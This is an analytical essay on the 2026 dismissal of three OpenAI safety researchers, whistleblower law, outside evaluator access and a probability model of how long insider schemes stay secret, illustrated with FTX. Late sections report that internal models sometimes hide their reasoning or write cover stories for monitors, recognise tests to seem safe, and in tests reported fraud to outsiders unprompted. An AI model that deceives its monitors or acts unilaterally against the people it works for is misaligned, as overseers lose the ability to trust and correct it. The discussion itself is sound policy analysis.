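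On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The third, Jasmine Wang, had helped lead its work on safety cases, documents that set out the evidence that an AI system is safe enough to train or use.

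OpenAI has described the alleged misconduct only in general terms. It wrote on X that a thorough investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). A spokesperson told the news site TechCrunch that a "pattern of misconduct" went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator. *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a summary of the TechCrunch report, notes that the company did not directly say which policies the researchers had broken. In an internal memo, the company praised the researchers' work and told staff, "We do not terminate employees for raising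 concerns."

The three researchers replied on 8 October in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say they never dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Each also posted an account of the dismissal, and Forlini (2026) reported several of the details in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

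| Researcher | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator | Talking to METR was his job, and the company was still writing the rules for it |
| Wang | She had accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her the access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked; she reported opening a sensitive message within minutes |
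| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He was working with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing anything |

They also denied leaking a story to The Information, a technology news site, about a technique used in OpenAI's Astra model. The story, published on 1 September, raised the fear that new model designs would be harder to monitor. Researchers currently watch for misbehaviour partly by reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works, and some designs could make that reasoning unreadable. The letter says the leak damaged the researchers' own efforts to get several companies to agree on limits to such designs. It also mentions a rumour that they had shared a board-level memo, and says nobody at OpenAI asked them about it.

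The two sides contradict each other less than they seem to. OpenAI says it found violations but has not said what they were. The researchers can respond only to the reasons they were given and the rumours they have heard, so they may be answering the wrong charge. OpenAI may have good reasons for withholding details, since they could reveal the sensitive information again or lead to a defamation claim, but without them its version is impossible to check. As of 11 October, Bot Mutiny knew of no outside review that had tested either account.

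Balesni went further and wrote that OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. Wang warned that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next". These are their conclusions about OpenAI's motives, and they have a strong interest in clearing their names, just as OpenAI has a strong interest in defending its decision.

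In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026), writing with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, used the case to argue against voluntary regulation. All three help AI whistleblowers, and Koch runs the AI Whistleblower Initiative, so they have an interest in stronger protections. They point out that two days before the dismissals, OpenAI's president had signed a White House accord that included a promise to work with an outside auditor. They argue that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for doing it. That assumes the sharing was the true and only reason for the firings, which the two sides dispute. Their stronger point is that OpenAI kept quiet about at least one other incident for weeks, until outside investigators found it. That doesn't explain why OpenAI fired the three employees, but it does show why contact between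 its staff and outside evaluators is worth protecting.

### What METR was doing there

OpenAI had asked METR to investigate the Hugging Face attack independently, and METR published its report in late August. Korbak was the technical contact. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI had already listed METR among the outside groups that tested its o3 model before release.

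METR (2026) disclosed that it tested another OpenAI model in June 2026 under a non-disclosure agreement, and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its published findings. If similar terms applied to the investigation, telling METR too much would be a much smaller breach than telling a journalist, because METR would already have been bound to keep the information secret. But such terms also let the company decide what an evaluator may see, and an employee who quietly provides more overrides that decision.

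The rules for evaluators were changing at the time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors on 22 September. One of them gives the company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. This fits the letter's claim that internal policies "were being developed in real time" during the investigation. It doesn't settle whether OpenAI already had a clear rule against whatever the three did, because a company can have a clear general rule on confidential information and a very unclear exception for evaluators.

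### How a court tests the company's reason

If any of the three sued for retaliation, the dispute would probably be over whether the employer's stated reason was a pretext, given to hide the real one. Mishandling information is an especially convenient pretext because almost anyone who raises a detailed concern has handled sensitive information to do it. It is also a legitimate reason to fire someone who has actually done it, especially at a company that foreign governments want to steal from.

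In *Guz v. Bechtel National* (2000), the California Supreme Court said that an employer's true reasons for firing someone need not be wise or correct, as long as the law does not forbid them. A company that fired an employee because it honestly but wrongly believed they had leaked a document would therefore have a defence.

The rule of proof in section 1102.5 helps employees somewhat, because they don't have to show that the employer's stated reason was false, only that the protected report also contributed to the decision. The employer's burden of proof is heavier, but employers can still meet it. In *Vatalaro v. County of Sacramento* (2022), a California appeals court applied this rule and decided for the employer without a trial because the evidence of insubordination was so strong.

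The most revealing evidence is usually how the company treated other people who did the same thing. Suppose ten employees sent an evaluator similar notes without permission, two of them had reported a breach of law to their managers, and the company fired only those two. The chance of picking that pair at random would be one in 45, or about 2%. The company would need to explain its choice, perhaps by showing that those two sets of notes were much more sensitive. If it had fired all ten, the reports would look irrelevant to the firings.

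Courts also look at timing, but it can mislead. In *Clark County School District v. Breeden* (2001), the Supreme Court held that going ahead with a plan the employer was already considering is not evidence of retaliation, even if the employee has complained in the meantime. A judge would also ask whether the rule existed in writing before the employee broke it, whether the decision-makers knew about the report, and whether the company's explanation had changed. Misconduct that the company discovers only after the firing cannot have been the reason for it, though under *McKennon v. Nashville Banner* (1995) it can reduce what the worker recovers.

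The public facts of the OpenAI case are consistent with either retaliation or a leak investigation. All three researchers posted in September about safety or about slowing the development of frontier models, and they had lost their jobs by about the end of the month. But The Information had published its story on 1 September, and an investigation into leaks would have ended at about the same time as the researchers lost their jobs. OpenAI's public explanation has changed little since the first report, which helps the company. Korbak says that OpenAI gave him a different, narrower reason, and only verbally. If he is right, a court would want OpenAI to explain the difference.

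The researchers write in their letter that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition on pacing the frontier. OpenAI plainly did not dismiss them all, so it probably would not have fired anyone merely for signing. A more useful comparison would be with other employees who gave evaluators information during the investigation and kept their jobs. Only OpenAI knows who they are and what they shared, but a lawsuit could force it to disclose this.

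### Is talking to an evaluator protected?

The evidence about motive matters only if the employee made a protected report. California employers can dismiss staff without a good reason, so firing someone for a conversation the law does not protect is usually lawful, even if the person was following company policy.

Talking to an outside evaluator is probably not protected in itself. Section 1102.5 protects reports to the government and to people inside the company with authority over the employee or the power to investigate. METR is a private nonprofit. A lawyer could argue that a company gives an evaluator the power to investigate by asking it to do so, but the section refers to "another employee", and METR's staff are not OpenAI employees. S. 1792 is worded a little more loosely, since it protects reports to people the worker reasonably believes can investigate the misconduct, but it still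 seems to be meant for reports to the company's own people.

Protection also depends on what the employee says. Suppose an engineer told an evaluator that the company had stopped following its published framework. Telling a manager the same thing would be a protected report of a breach of law. If the engineer told the evaluator only that a new model was hard to monitor, there might be no breach to report. A covered employee could try to rely on SB 53's right to report a catastrophic danger, but only after telling one of the recipients the law lists, and evaluators are not on that list.

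Korbak said, "Talking to METR was my job." That is a good answer to the charge that he broke the rules, but it doesn't make the conversation a protected report. The fact that it was his job would not count against him either, because section 1102.5 covers disclosures that are part of an employee's normal duties. The safest course for someone in his position is to send any concern about a breach of law to a manager or the Attorney General in writing before discussing it with an evaluator. The employee will then have made at least one report that the law clearly protects if the company fires them.

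Another California law might cover the researchers' public posts. Sections 1101 and 1102 of the Labor Code forbid employers from controlling their employees' political activities, and the California Supreme Court has read "political" broadly enough to include campaigning for a cause. A call to slow down AI development might qualify. The researchers would still have to prove that OpenAI dismissed them because of the posts.

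### New rules for evaluators

The letter asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors and to explain clearly how employees may work with them. The researchers feared that the company would use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR, but on 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the four organisations whose staff would work inside the company. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts.

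The access is narrower than Sam Altman suggested in September, when he promised evaluators "employee-like access". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four evaluators seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI responded that the industry has no standards yet for this work, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors may ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

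Under the rules on conversations, if an employee who is not on the list approaches Apollo's team, the team must bring OpenAI in before any substantive discussion. An employee who suspected senior people of running an insider scheme would therefore risk alerting them by approaching the team.

Apollo's team also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team establishes it independently, according to the terms quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The restriction is sensible because office gossip can be wrong. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so publicly and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement.

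The new system reduces one danger that the October dispute exposed, because an employee on the approved list now has much better evidence that a conversation was authorised. But the list also makes it easier for the company to prove a breach by anyone who isn't on it.

### What the companies promise their staff

All five of the leading American labs have published some promise to employees who raise concerns, although the promises differ in scope:

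| Company | Where the promise appears | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Raising Concerns Policy, published in October 2024 | An anonymous reporting line, a ban on retaliation, and freedom to report to government agencies |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, October 2024 version | Anonymous reports that the company has broken the policy, protection from retaliation, and no non-disparagement terms that discourage staff from raising safety concerns |
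| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct | A helpline, and a ban on retaliation for reporting possible breaches of the code, company policy or the law |
| Meta | Code of conduct | An anonymous reporting channel and a ban on retaliation for reports made in good faith |
| xAI | Risk management framework, August 2025 | Protection for staff who tell government agencies about imminent threats to public safety |

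xAI's promise is the narrowest. A researcher who expected a model to become dangerous in a year would not be reporting an imminent threat. Google's and Meta's codes were written for huge companies with many kinds of misconduct, and they work best when someone has broken a rule. Anthropic's policy is more useful for the dangers that AI researchers worry about, because it lets staff report that the company has failed to take the precautions it promised.

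Companies can usually change these documents when they like, and an employee may struggle to enforce them in court. But if a large developer includes a promise in its frontier AI framework, SB 53 requires the developer to follow it. The Attorney General could seek a penalty for a breach, though the money would not go to the employee.

A written policy against retaliation also does little to settle a dispute about why an employee was dismissed. OpenAI already had a public policy banning retaliation when it dismissed the three researchers, and it says it followed that policy.

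There is little evidence on whether staff know about these channels and trust them. In the AI Whistleblower Initiative's survey of lab staff, every respondent lacked confidence in the government, but this is better evidence of how staff view officials than of how they view company hotlines. The initiative, Koch's group, also has an interest in the result. The fired OpenAI researchers say their former colleagues are now afraid to speak, but they offer no figures, and colleagues who are afraid would be unlikely to confirm it by name.

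The companies could provide better evidence by publishing how many reports their internal channels receive, how many come from people who give their names, and how many lead to a change. Warren and Trahan asked OpenAI for similar figures in August 2024. SB 53 will not produce these figures, because the Attorney General's annual summary covers reports made to the state, not to a company's internal channel.

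## How many people can keep an insider scheme secret?

Three people could plausibly keep an insider scheme secret for years, while a hundred probably could not. Stronger whistleblower protection matters most for schemes between those sizes. It can also help expose a very small scheme, but only if someone outside the group notices something.

### A simple model

Suppose that N people know about a scheme and that each has the same chance, p, of exposing it in any one year, whatever the others do. One person stays silent for a year with probability 1 − p. For everyone to stay silent for t years, this has to happen N × t times, so the chance of exposure is:

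1 − (1 − p)^(Nt)

"Exposure" here means that someone able to stop the scheme learns of it and acts. So p combines all five steps a report has to get through, from seeing the scheme to persuading the recipient to act.

If p is 1%, a scheme involving ten people has about an 18% chance of being exposed within two years, and one involving a hundred has about an 87% chance. The last column shows the chances if stronger protection raised p to 3%.

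| People who know | Chance of exposure in two years, p = 1% | Chance of exposure in two years, p = 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6% | 17% |
| 10 | 18% | 46% |
| 27 | 42% | 81% |
| 100 | 87% | 99.8% |

Whistleblower protection nearly triples the risk of exposure for a group of three, but the group would still keep its secret five times out of six. A group of 100 would probably be exposed even without protection, so protection mainly speeds up exposure, which becomes more likely than not after about three months instead of eight. Protection increases the chance of exposure most for a group of 27, by 39 percentage points.

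Both values of p are illustrative. A law could triple p only if fear of retaliation kept most people quiet. If two-thirds of those who recognised a scheme would report it without legal protection, even a perfect law could raise p by at most half.

### What real secrets suggest about p

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to estimate p from history. He wanted to know whether famous conspiracy theories, such as a faked moon landing, could have stayed secret for as long as their believers suppose. His formula for the chance of exposure is:

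1 − e^(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

The inner part, 1 − (1 − p)^N, is the chance that at least one of N people leaks in a year. Grimes treats it as the average number of leaks a year, and the rest of the formula gives the chance of at least one leak in t years. For ten people over two years at a p of 1%, that chance is 17%, almost the same as in the simple model. For a hundred people it is only 72%, because the average in the formula can never exceed one leak a year. This limit also explains why exposure times in his results change little with the number of people involved. A moon-landing hoax involving 411,000 people would take 3.7 years to reach a 95% chance of exposure, and a suppressed cancer cure involving 714,000 would take 3.2 years. With a billion people, the formula would still give three years.

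Grimes estimated p from three real scandals. He assumed that each had reached at least an even chance of exposure by the time it came out, and calculated p from that assumption.

| Scandal | People counted | Years until exposure | Lowest p per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the US National Security Agency's internet surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 0.0004% |
| Tuskegee, where US health officials left Black men's syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 0.0004% |
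| Unsound forensic tests at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 0.02% |

If these figures applied to an insider scheme, ten people keeping it secret for two years would face a risk of exposure between about 1 in 12,000 and 1 in 200. But Grimes meant the figures as lower limits. To give conspirators every advantage, he counted far more people than could have known the secret, including the agency's entire staff for PRISM.

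The estimate of p depends heavily on how many people are counted as knowing the secret. Only 28 FBI agents worked on the hair analysis at the centre of the forensic scandal, and counting them alone raises p to about 0.4%. If only a dozen people at the National Security Agency had understood the whole of PRISM, p would be about 1%. The data are therefore compatible with the 1% used in the simple model, but also with values thousands of times smaller.

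The paper also contained a mathematical mistake. Its curves were supposed to show the chance that the secret had come out by a given time, but some of them fell as conspirators died. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, points out that an exposed conspiracy cannot become secret again. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced the formula with one that adds up the risk year by year as the number of conspirators changes. His results for groups of constant size did not change, so the correction does not affect anything here that relies on them.

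In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, Hagen (2022) raises objections that no correction could fix. Grimes could study only secrets that came out, and nobody knows how many never did. This gap would make his estimate of p too high, while the inflated headcounts make it too low, and there is no way to tell which error is larger. Grimes thinks the true p is probably higher than his estimate, since even small conspiracies such as Watergate have been exposed quickly.

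Hagen also disputes the assumption that a single leak is enough. In 2006 Mark Klein, a technician at AT&T, alleged that the telephone company was giving the National Security Agency access to vast amounts of data. The press reported it and Congress took an interest, but little changed. Two of the agency's own staff also spoke up, with no more success. Edward Snowden succeeded in 2013 because he had documents. At Tuskegee, Peter Buxtun tried repeatedly before anyone paid attention, and a group that included health service employees sent an editorial to two national newspapers and got no response. In the simple model, if half of all reports had no effect, a p of 1% would drop to 0.5%, and the chance of exposing a scheme involving a hundred people within two years would fall from 87% to 63%.

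Some schemes need to stay secret only briefly. Executives who trade on an unreleased model's findings might finish in a month. If p is 1%, ten people run less than a 1% risk of exposure in that time, and tripling p would raise the risk to only about 2.5%. A later report could still lead to prosecution, but it would come too late to prevent the trades.

### Why silence is not independent

The model treats each person's decision as independent, but real insiders choose one another. A chief executive who wanted help with a scheme would ask people who were loyal, ambitious or already compromised, so their p might be 0.1% a year rather than 1%. Ten such people would have only a 2% chance of exposure in two years. If one colleague outside the group can see some trace of the scheme and has a 10% chance a year of exposing it, the total rises to 21%.

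Hagen reports an observation by the philosopher M Dentith that the three people who exposed the scandals Grimes used were not conspirators. Frederic Whitehurst, for example, had taken no part in the fraud he revealed at the FBI laboratory. Hagen adds that all three worked in or for the organisation concerned, which put them in a position to find out.

Shared guilt also keeps members of a group quiet. Anyone who has helped break into a rival's computers risks prison by reporting it, and a whistleblower law protects that person's job but gives no immunity from prosecution. The risk often grows as the scheme goes on, but Grimes's model does not include this effect. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, a later paper that restates the model, calls the process "memoryless", meaning that someone who has kept quiet for three years is as likely to talk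 next year as someone who learned the secret yesterday.

When people in a group are similar in their willingness to talk, large schemes are more likely to stay secret than the formula suggests. If nobody would ever talk in half of all schemes, and each person in the other half had a 2% chance a year of exposing the scheme, the average would still be 1%. But the chance of exposing a scheme with 100 people within two years would fall from 87% to 49%, because in half of schemes adding people adds no risk.

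Reports can also encourage other reports, much as Coxon's public warning led two Anthropic employees to support him by name. This would help most if the authorities had ignored the first report, since a second witness makes the first more credible. The prospect of support from others does less to produce the first report, and may even delay it, because nobody will speak if everyone is waiting for somebody else to go first. Colleagues who see the first person lose their job may also decide to keep quiet.

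An anti-retaliation law offers little to a willing accomplice, who does not want to report the scheme and has a lot to lose by doing so. It can help a reluctant accomplice who wants to get out early. But it mainly helps people who were never supposed to know about the scheme, such as a scheduler, security engineer or lawyer, and they have to discover it first.

### How FTX kept its secret

FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, also owned the trading firm Alameda Research. If a customer lost too much borrowed money, the exchange's software automatically sold the customer's assets. Reuters' *How a secret software change allowed FTX to use client money* (2022) describes how the chief engineer, Nishad Singh, changed the code in mid-2020 to exempt Alameda. Over the next two years, FTX secretly lent Alameda billions of dollars that belonged to other customers.

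Former executives told Reuters that only Singh, Bankman-Fried and a few others at the top knew of the exemption. Ordinary staff tracked customers' money on a dashboard that left out Alameda's withdrawals. Co-founder Gary Wang later testified that he had given Alameda a $65 billion line of credit (Fortune, 2023). Only a few dozen other traders had credit lines of $1 million or more, and none of them could withdraw the money.

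If five people knew for about 28 months before the collapse, and the chance of exposure were 1% per person per year, the total chance of exposure would be 11%. FTX's success in keeping the secret is therefore about what the simple model would predict. But people outside the circle saw parts of the scheme, and what happened to their concerns is more instructive.

In May 2022, staff at LedgerX, an American exchange that FTX had bought, were checking whether they could use FTX's code in the United States when one of them noticed that it gave Alameda special treatment in several places and told the chief risk officer, Julie Schoening. McCarthy's *Fired FTX worker who flagged Alameda back door* relays a Wall Street Journal report that Schoening attributed this to looser rules offshore but agreed that they should clean it up. She told LedgerX's chief executive, who raised it with Singh. Singh removed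 a section of code, which the chief executive thought had solved the problem, but *FTX Employees Knew About the Backdoor to Alameda Months Before Collapse* (Crawley, 2023) reports that it had not. LedgerX fired Schoening in August amid suggestions that she had irritated her bosses by raising such problems. LedgerX's later owner says it found no evidence that any employee knew of code that let Alameda take customers' assets.

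According to the Journal, the concern failed at two of the five steps. The staff saw the exemption but did not recognise it as a way to take customers' money, and their report ended up with Singh, who had written the code. Protection against retaliation might have saved Schoening's job, but it would not have helped her understand what she was looking at or realise that Singh was the wrong person to ask.

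Even people much closer to the top had trouble recognising the scheme. *Report of Robert J. Cleary, Examiner* (Cleary, 2024), which reviewed the investigations into FTX for the bankruptcy court, says that two of the group's senior lawyers learned of the exemption in the summer of 2022 or soon after. One testified that he did not know it let Alameda withdraw customers' money until Singh told him on 7 November, four days before the bankruptcy. Investigators found no evidence that the other ever knew. Singh pleaded guilty to fraud. According to White, who covered the trial in a newsletter, he testified that he understood what was going on only that September, and that the first version of Alameda's privilege had a legitimate purpose. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but Wang agreed about the original purpose.

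### What FTX paid its whistleblowers

FTX kept no record of complaints, so the law firm Quinn Emanuel searched its severance agreements for them. Cleary reports that the firm found settlements worth more than $25 million with seven whistleblowers. It concluded that FTX's lawyers had paid to settle the complaints without properly investigating them. Four of the cases show the pattern:

| Whistleblower's job | What the whistleblower alleged | What happened |
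|---|---|---|
| Employee of FTX's American exchange | Market manipulation and insider trading | $1.8 million after less than two months' work |
| Lawyer at Alameda | Handling customers' money without the right licence | Fired, then paid $2 million after less than three months' work |
| Compliance employee | Weak controls on money laundering | Fired after three months, then paid about three times the annual salary |
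| Executive at the American exchange | Misleading regulators and investors | Told to apologise to Bankman-Fried, then resigned with more than $16 million |

After settling the first case, FTX hired the whistleblower's lawyers for five years at more than $200,000 a month. By the time FTX went bankrupt, the lawyers had produced one three-page memo.

Most of these complaints did not concern the secret exemption. Cleary understood that a small group of executives had carried out the core fraud, and the whistleblowers evidently saw other misconduct. One, however, alleged that FTX was mixing customers' funds with its own, which was central to the fraud. Later inquiries found that the company had dismissed this person for inappropriate conduct, which may have made the allegation easier to ignore. A serious investigation of almost any of the complaints might have uncovered the rest of the misconduct.

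At least seven people complained, but none of their complaints ended the scheme. The chance that someone complains can therefore be much higher than p, the chance that the complaint exposes anything. The payments also point to a drawback of stronger protection. A law that gives dismissed workers a better claim increases what a company will pay to settle. The worker gets fair compensation, perhaps more, but the authorities may learn nothing. Rule 21F-17 forbids a settlement from blocking reports to the SEC, but it does not require a worker who has just received $2 million to make one.

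FTX fell because press reports about its finances frightened customers into withdrawing their money. On 9 November 2022, two days before the bankruptcy, Ryan Salame, one of Bankman-Fried's closest associates, told regulators in the Bahamas that Alameda had received customers' assets, according to Fortune (2022). He said that only three people could have authorised the transfer. Bankman-Fried's inner circle stayed loyal until the scheme was already failing and the money was gone.

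### When AI does the work

In its October 2026 filing for a stock-market listing, Anthropic disclosed that Claude now writes 90% of its own code, according to LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026). The company wants to automate research next. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic's core business plan is for AI to improve AI, and that the company will otherwise lose to its rivals.

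Engineers who use AI models to write code still decide what to build and check at least some of the results. But an engineer who approves thousands of lines written by a model may miss a secret exemption that they would have known about if they had written it by hand. In FTX's code, Singh left a note telling colleagues to be "extra careful not to liquidate" Alameda. If no colleague had to maintain the code, a scheme could go without such a note and would be harder to discover by accident.

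*AI-Enabled Coups* raises the concern that AI could reduce the number of people a scheme needs, leaving fewer potential witnesses. If p, the yearly chance that any one participant exposes the scheme, is 1%, a two-year scheme involving 100 people has an 87% chance of exposure. If AI did the work of 90 of them, the chance would fall to 18%, and with only three people left it would be 6%. To bring it back to 87%, legal protection would have to raise p to nearly 10% for the group of ten and about 28% for the group of three. No plausible change in the law would raise p that far for three hand-picked accomplices.

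AI could also make schemes easier to find. The LedgerX staff found Alameda's privileges while reading the code for another reason, and a company could have a model check all its code every night for that kind of exception. Models that do a scheme's work also leave records of their instructions, unless the insiders can delete them. Somebody outside the group would still have to see the results. The records may also become less informative, since Mills' sources say that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a cover story for the people monitoring them.

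### Can a model refuse, or report?

An AI model that does the work of human accomplices might also report the scheme, as a reluctant accomplice might. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it disclosed that the model sometimes reported apparent fraud to outside authorities in tests that gave it access to email and told it to act boldly. Outside testers then got similar behaviour from other companies' models. The tests were artificial and designed to provoke a reaction, so they show that models can do this but not how often they would in ordinary use.

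Developers generally want their models to refuse rather than report. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude tells it not to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. It compares Claude to the soldiers and officials whose refusal has stopped past attempts. But it also tells Claude to rule out reporting people to outsiders without authorisation, at least for now, because Claude's judgement is not yet reliable enough. OpenAI's public specification for its models also sets some limits that users and outside developers cannot override.

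Caution about letting models report wrongdoing is reasonable because a model has only part of the relevant information, someone can feed it false evidence, and one that mistakes a security test for a crime could make the same false accusation thousands of times. The drawback is that when a model discovers an insider scheme and stops working on it, as it is supposed to, the insiders may be the only people who find out that it refused.

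Insiders may also be able to get around a model's refusal to help. For testing, AI companies keep versions of their models that lack the usual refusals, and someone who can retrain a model may be able to train them out. Refusals therefore hinder an executive who has to use the same internal model as everyone else more than they hinder the people who control its training. Retraining a model to remove refusals would take some work, which a colleague might notice.

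No whistleblower statute protects an AI model, but a model's refusal can still lead to a protected report if a person hears about it. Suppose a company sent every refusal involving a serious crime to a security team that did not answer to the person who made the request. An engineer on that team with reasonable grounds to suspect a crime could report it under section 1102.5, in effect taking the place of one of the human witnesses that AI had removed.

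### Lab staff do talk

The people who remain at these companies are not especially good at keeping secrets. In November 2026, more than two dozen sources told Mills about unreleased models. They said the models were difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests, and some feared that executives would choose profits over safety. Others speak under their own names, including the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who warned in September that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so they will seem safe even when they are not (Wright, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders*).

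These leaks are good evidence that confidentiality agreements do not silence everyone, but weaker evidence about p for an insider scheme. Suppose 5,000 people at the two companies knew roughly what the unreleased models could do, and 24 of them, or about 0.5%, spoke to Mills. If each member of a ten-person scheme had the same chance of talking, the chance that at least one of them would talk is about 5%.

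The sources were also voicing a worry that many of their colleagues shared, about a problem that was not any one person's crime. They could describe it in general terms, without naming anyone or handing over documents, but a description like that would not be enough to expose an insider scheme.

The large number of possible sources also protected them. A company that wants to find out which of 5,000 employees spoke to a reporter has little to go on. If only three people know about a scheme and the details appear in the press, the other two will have a very good idea who talked. So p is likely to fall as the group gets smaller, which makes a three-person scheme even safer from exposure than the model suggests. An employee outside the scheme who finds the one log file that gives it away is also easy to identify, because the company can check who opened the file. That employee cannot count on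 staying anonymous, and depends much more on the law than any of Mills' sources did.

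## Does legal protection lead to more reports and less wrongdoing?

In other industries, protecting workers who report wrongdoing has generally led to more reports and somewhat less wrongdoing, as long as employers who retaliate have a lot to lose. In the closest test of legal protection itself, workplace injuries fell by 11% to 13%. The evidence comes from factories, hospitals and company accounts, and some of it is more relevant to AI labs than the rest.

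### Who exposes corporate fraud?

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles on each case to work out who had first brought it to light. Management or the board revealed 64 of the frauds. A wide range of people exposed the other 152:

| Who exposed the fraud | Cases | Share |
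|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17% |
| Short-sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 22 | 14% |
| Financial analysts | 21 | 14% |
| Journalists and academics | 20 | 13% |
| Industry regulators and other government bodies | 20 | 13% |
| Auditors | 16 | 11% |
| SEC | 10 | 7% |
| Clients, competitors, shareholders and law firms | 17 | 11% |

Employees may deserve more credit than this, because insiders could have secretly tipped off some of the journalists and short-sellers. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had been fired, pushed out or given significantly different duties.

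Employees matter at least as much in exposing smaller frauds. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases worldwide, with a median loss of $104,000. Tips exposed 43% of them, and 55% of the tips came from employees, so employees' tips exposed roughly a quarter of all the frauds. The typical fraud ran for 12 months before it was detected. It lasted 11 months at organisations with a hotline or other formal reporting channel and 17 months at those without one, though organisations with hotlines may also be better run in other ways.

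Both sets of data include only frauds that somebody discovered, so they cannot show how many employees saw a fraud and said nothing, or whether a better law would have changed their minds. Finding out requires looking at what happens when employees have less to lose by speaking up.

### When firing a whistleblower gets harder

Courts in most American states now forbid firings that violate public policy. One state had this rule in 1970, 15 had it by 1980 and 42 by 1990. Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2022), in *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety*, compared injury rates in states that had just adopted the rule with rates in states that had not. Workplace injuries and illnesses fell by 11% to 13%. The effect appeared within a year and lasted for several years. By their estimate, the spread of the rule explains about 14% of the national decline in fatal injury rates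 in this period.

Two further results suggest the rule caused the improvement. Employers complied better with safety regulations after their state adopted it, and the effect was larger where workers had a union to help them use their rights. But the rule also protected workers who claimed compensation for an injury, so whistleblowing accounts for only part of the improvement.

State statutes had less effect than the courts' rule. Johnson and colleagues found only suggestive evidence that whistleblower statutes reduced injuries, and no evidence that statutes protecting compensation claims did. The statutes worked better where the penalties were large. The courts' rule could cost an employer more than a typical statute because a fired worker could win punitive damages, which can be considerable.

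This is a concern for California, where the courts' rule has existed since 1959. SB 53 adds a statute, but lawyers disagree about whether it allows damages. S. 1792, with double back pay and a jury trial, looks more like the kind of statute that worked.

The best-known null result concerns the whistleblower protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the law encouraged employees to report fraud: employees exposed 18% of the frauds before it and 13% afterwards. They suggest that keeping a job is little reward for an employee whose colleagues will shun them, and none if the fraud bankrupts the company.

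The drop in the employees' share is weaker evidence against legal protection than it looks, because that share can fall even if employees expose just as many frauds. The auditors' share rose from 6% to 24% over the same period, after other reforms gave them more reason to speak. Suppose employees had exposed 18 of 100 frauds and auditors 6. If auditors then exposed about 30 and everyone else exposed as many as before, the employees' share would fall to about 15%. The sample also included only 26 employee cases, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit from protection.

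Heese and Perez-Cavazos (2021), in *The effect of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, tested the role of fear more directly by studying large increases in unemployment benefits, which make losing a job less costly but have no other obvious connection with safety. After the increases, workers filed more safety complaints, and regulators found more violations and imposed more penalties. The effect was concentrated in firms where retaliation was more likely, such as those with poor employee relations. So fear had been stopping workers from filing some well-founded complaints.

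Discouraging reports seems to have the opposite effect. *When Labor Enforcement and Immigration Enforcement Collide* concludes that deterring workers from complaining makes workplaces less safe. This is relevant to the many lab employees whose right to stay in the country depends on their employer.

Employees also have to know that someone will take their reports seriously. *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) notes that employees often don't know about regulators' whistleblowing programmes or doubt that regulators will investigate their tips, and that regulators increasingly issue press releases to address this. California's Attorney General could try press releases too, at almost no cost.

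### Do cash rewards do more?

Under the False Claims Act, a person who knows that a company has defrauded the federal government can sue on the government's behalf and keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. These suits are most common in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% in other industries. The gap remained after they controlled for regulation and the number of management layers at companies in each industry.

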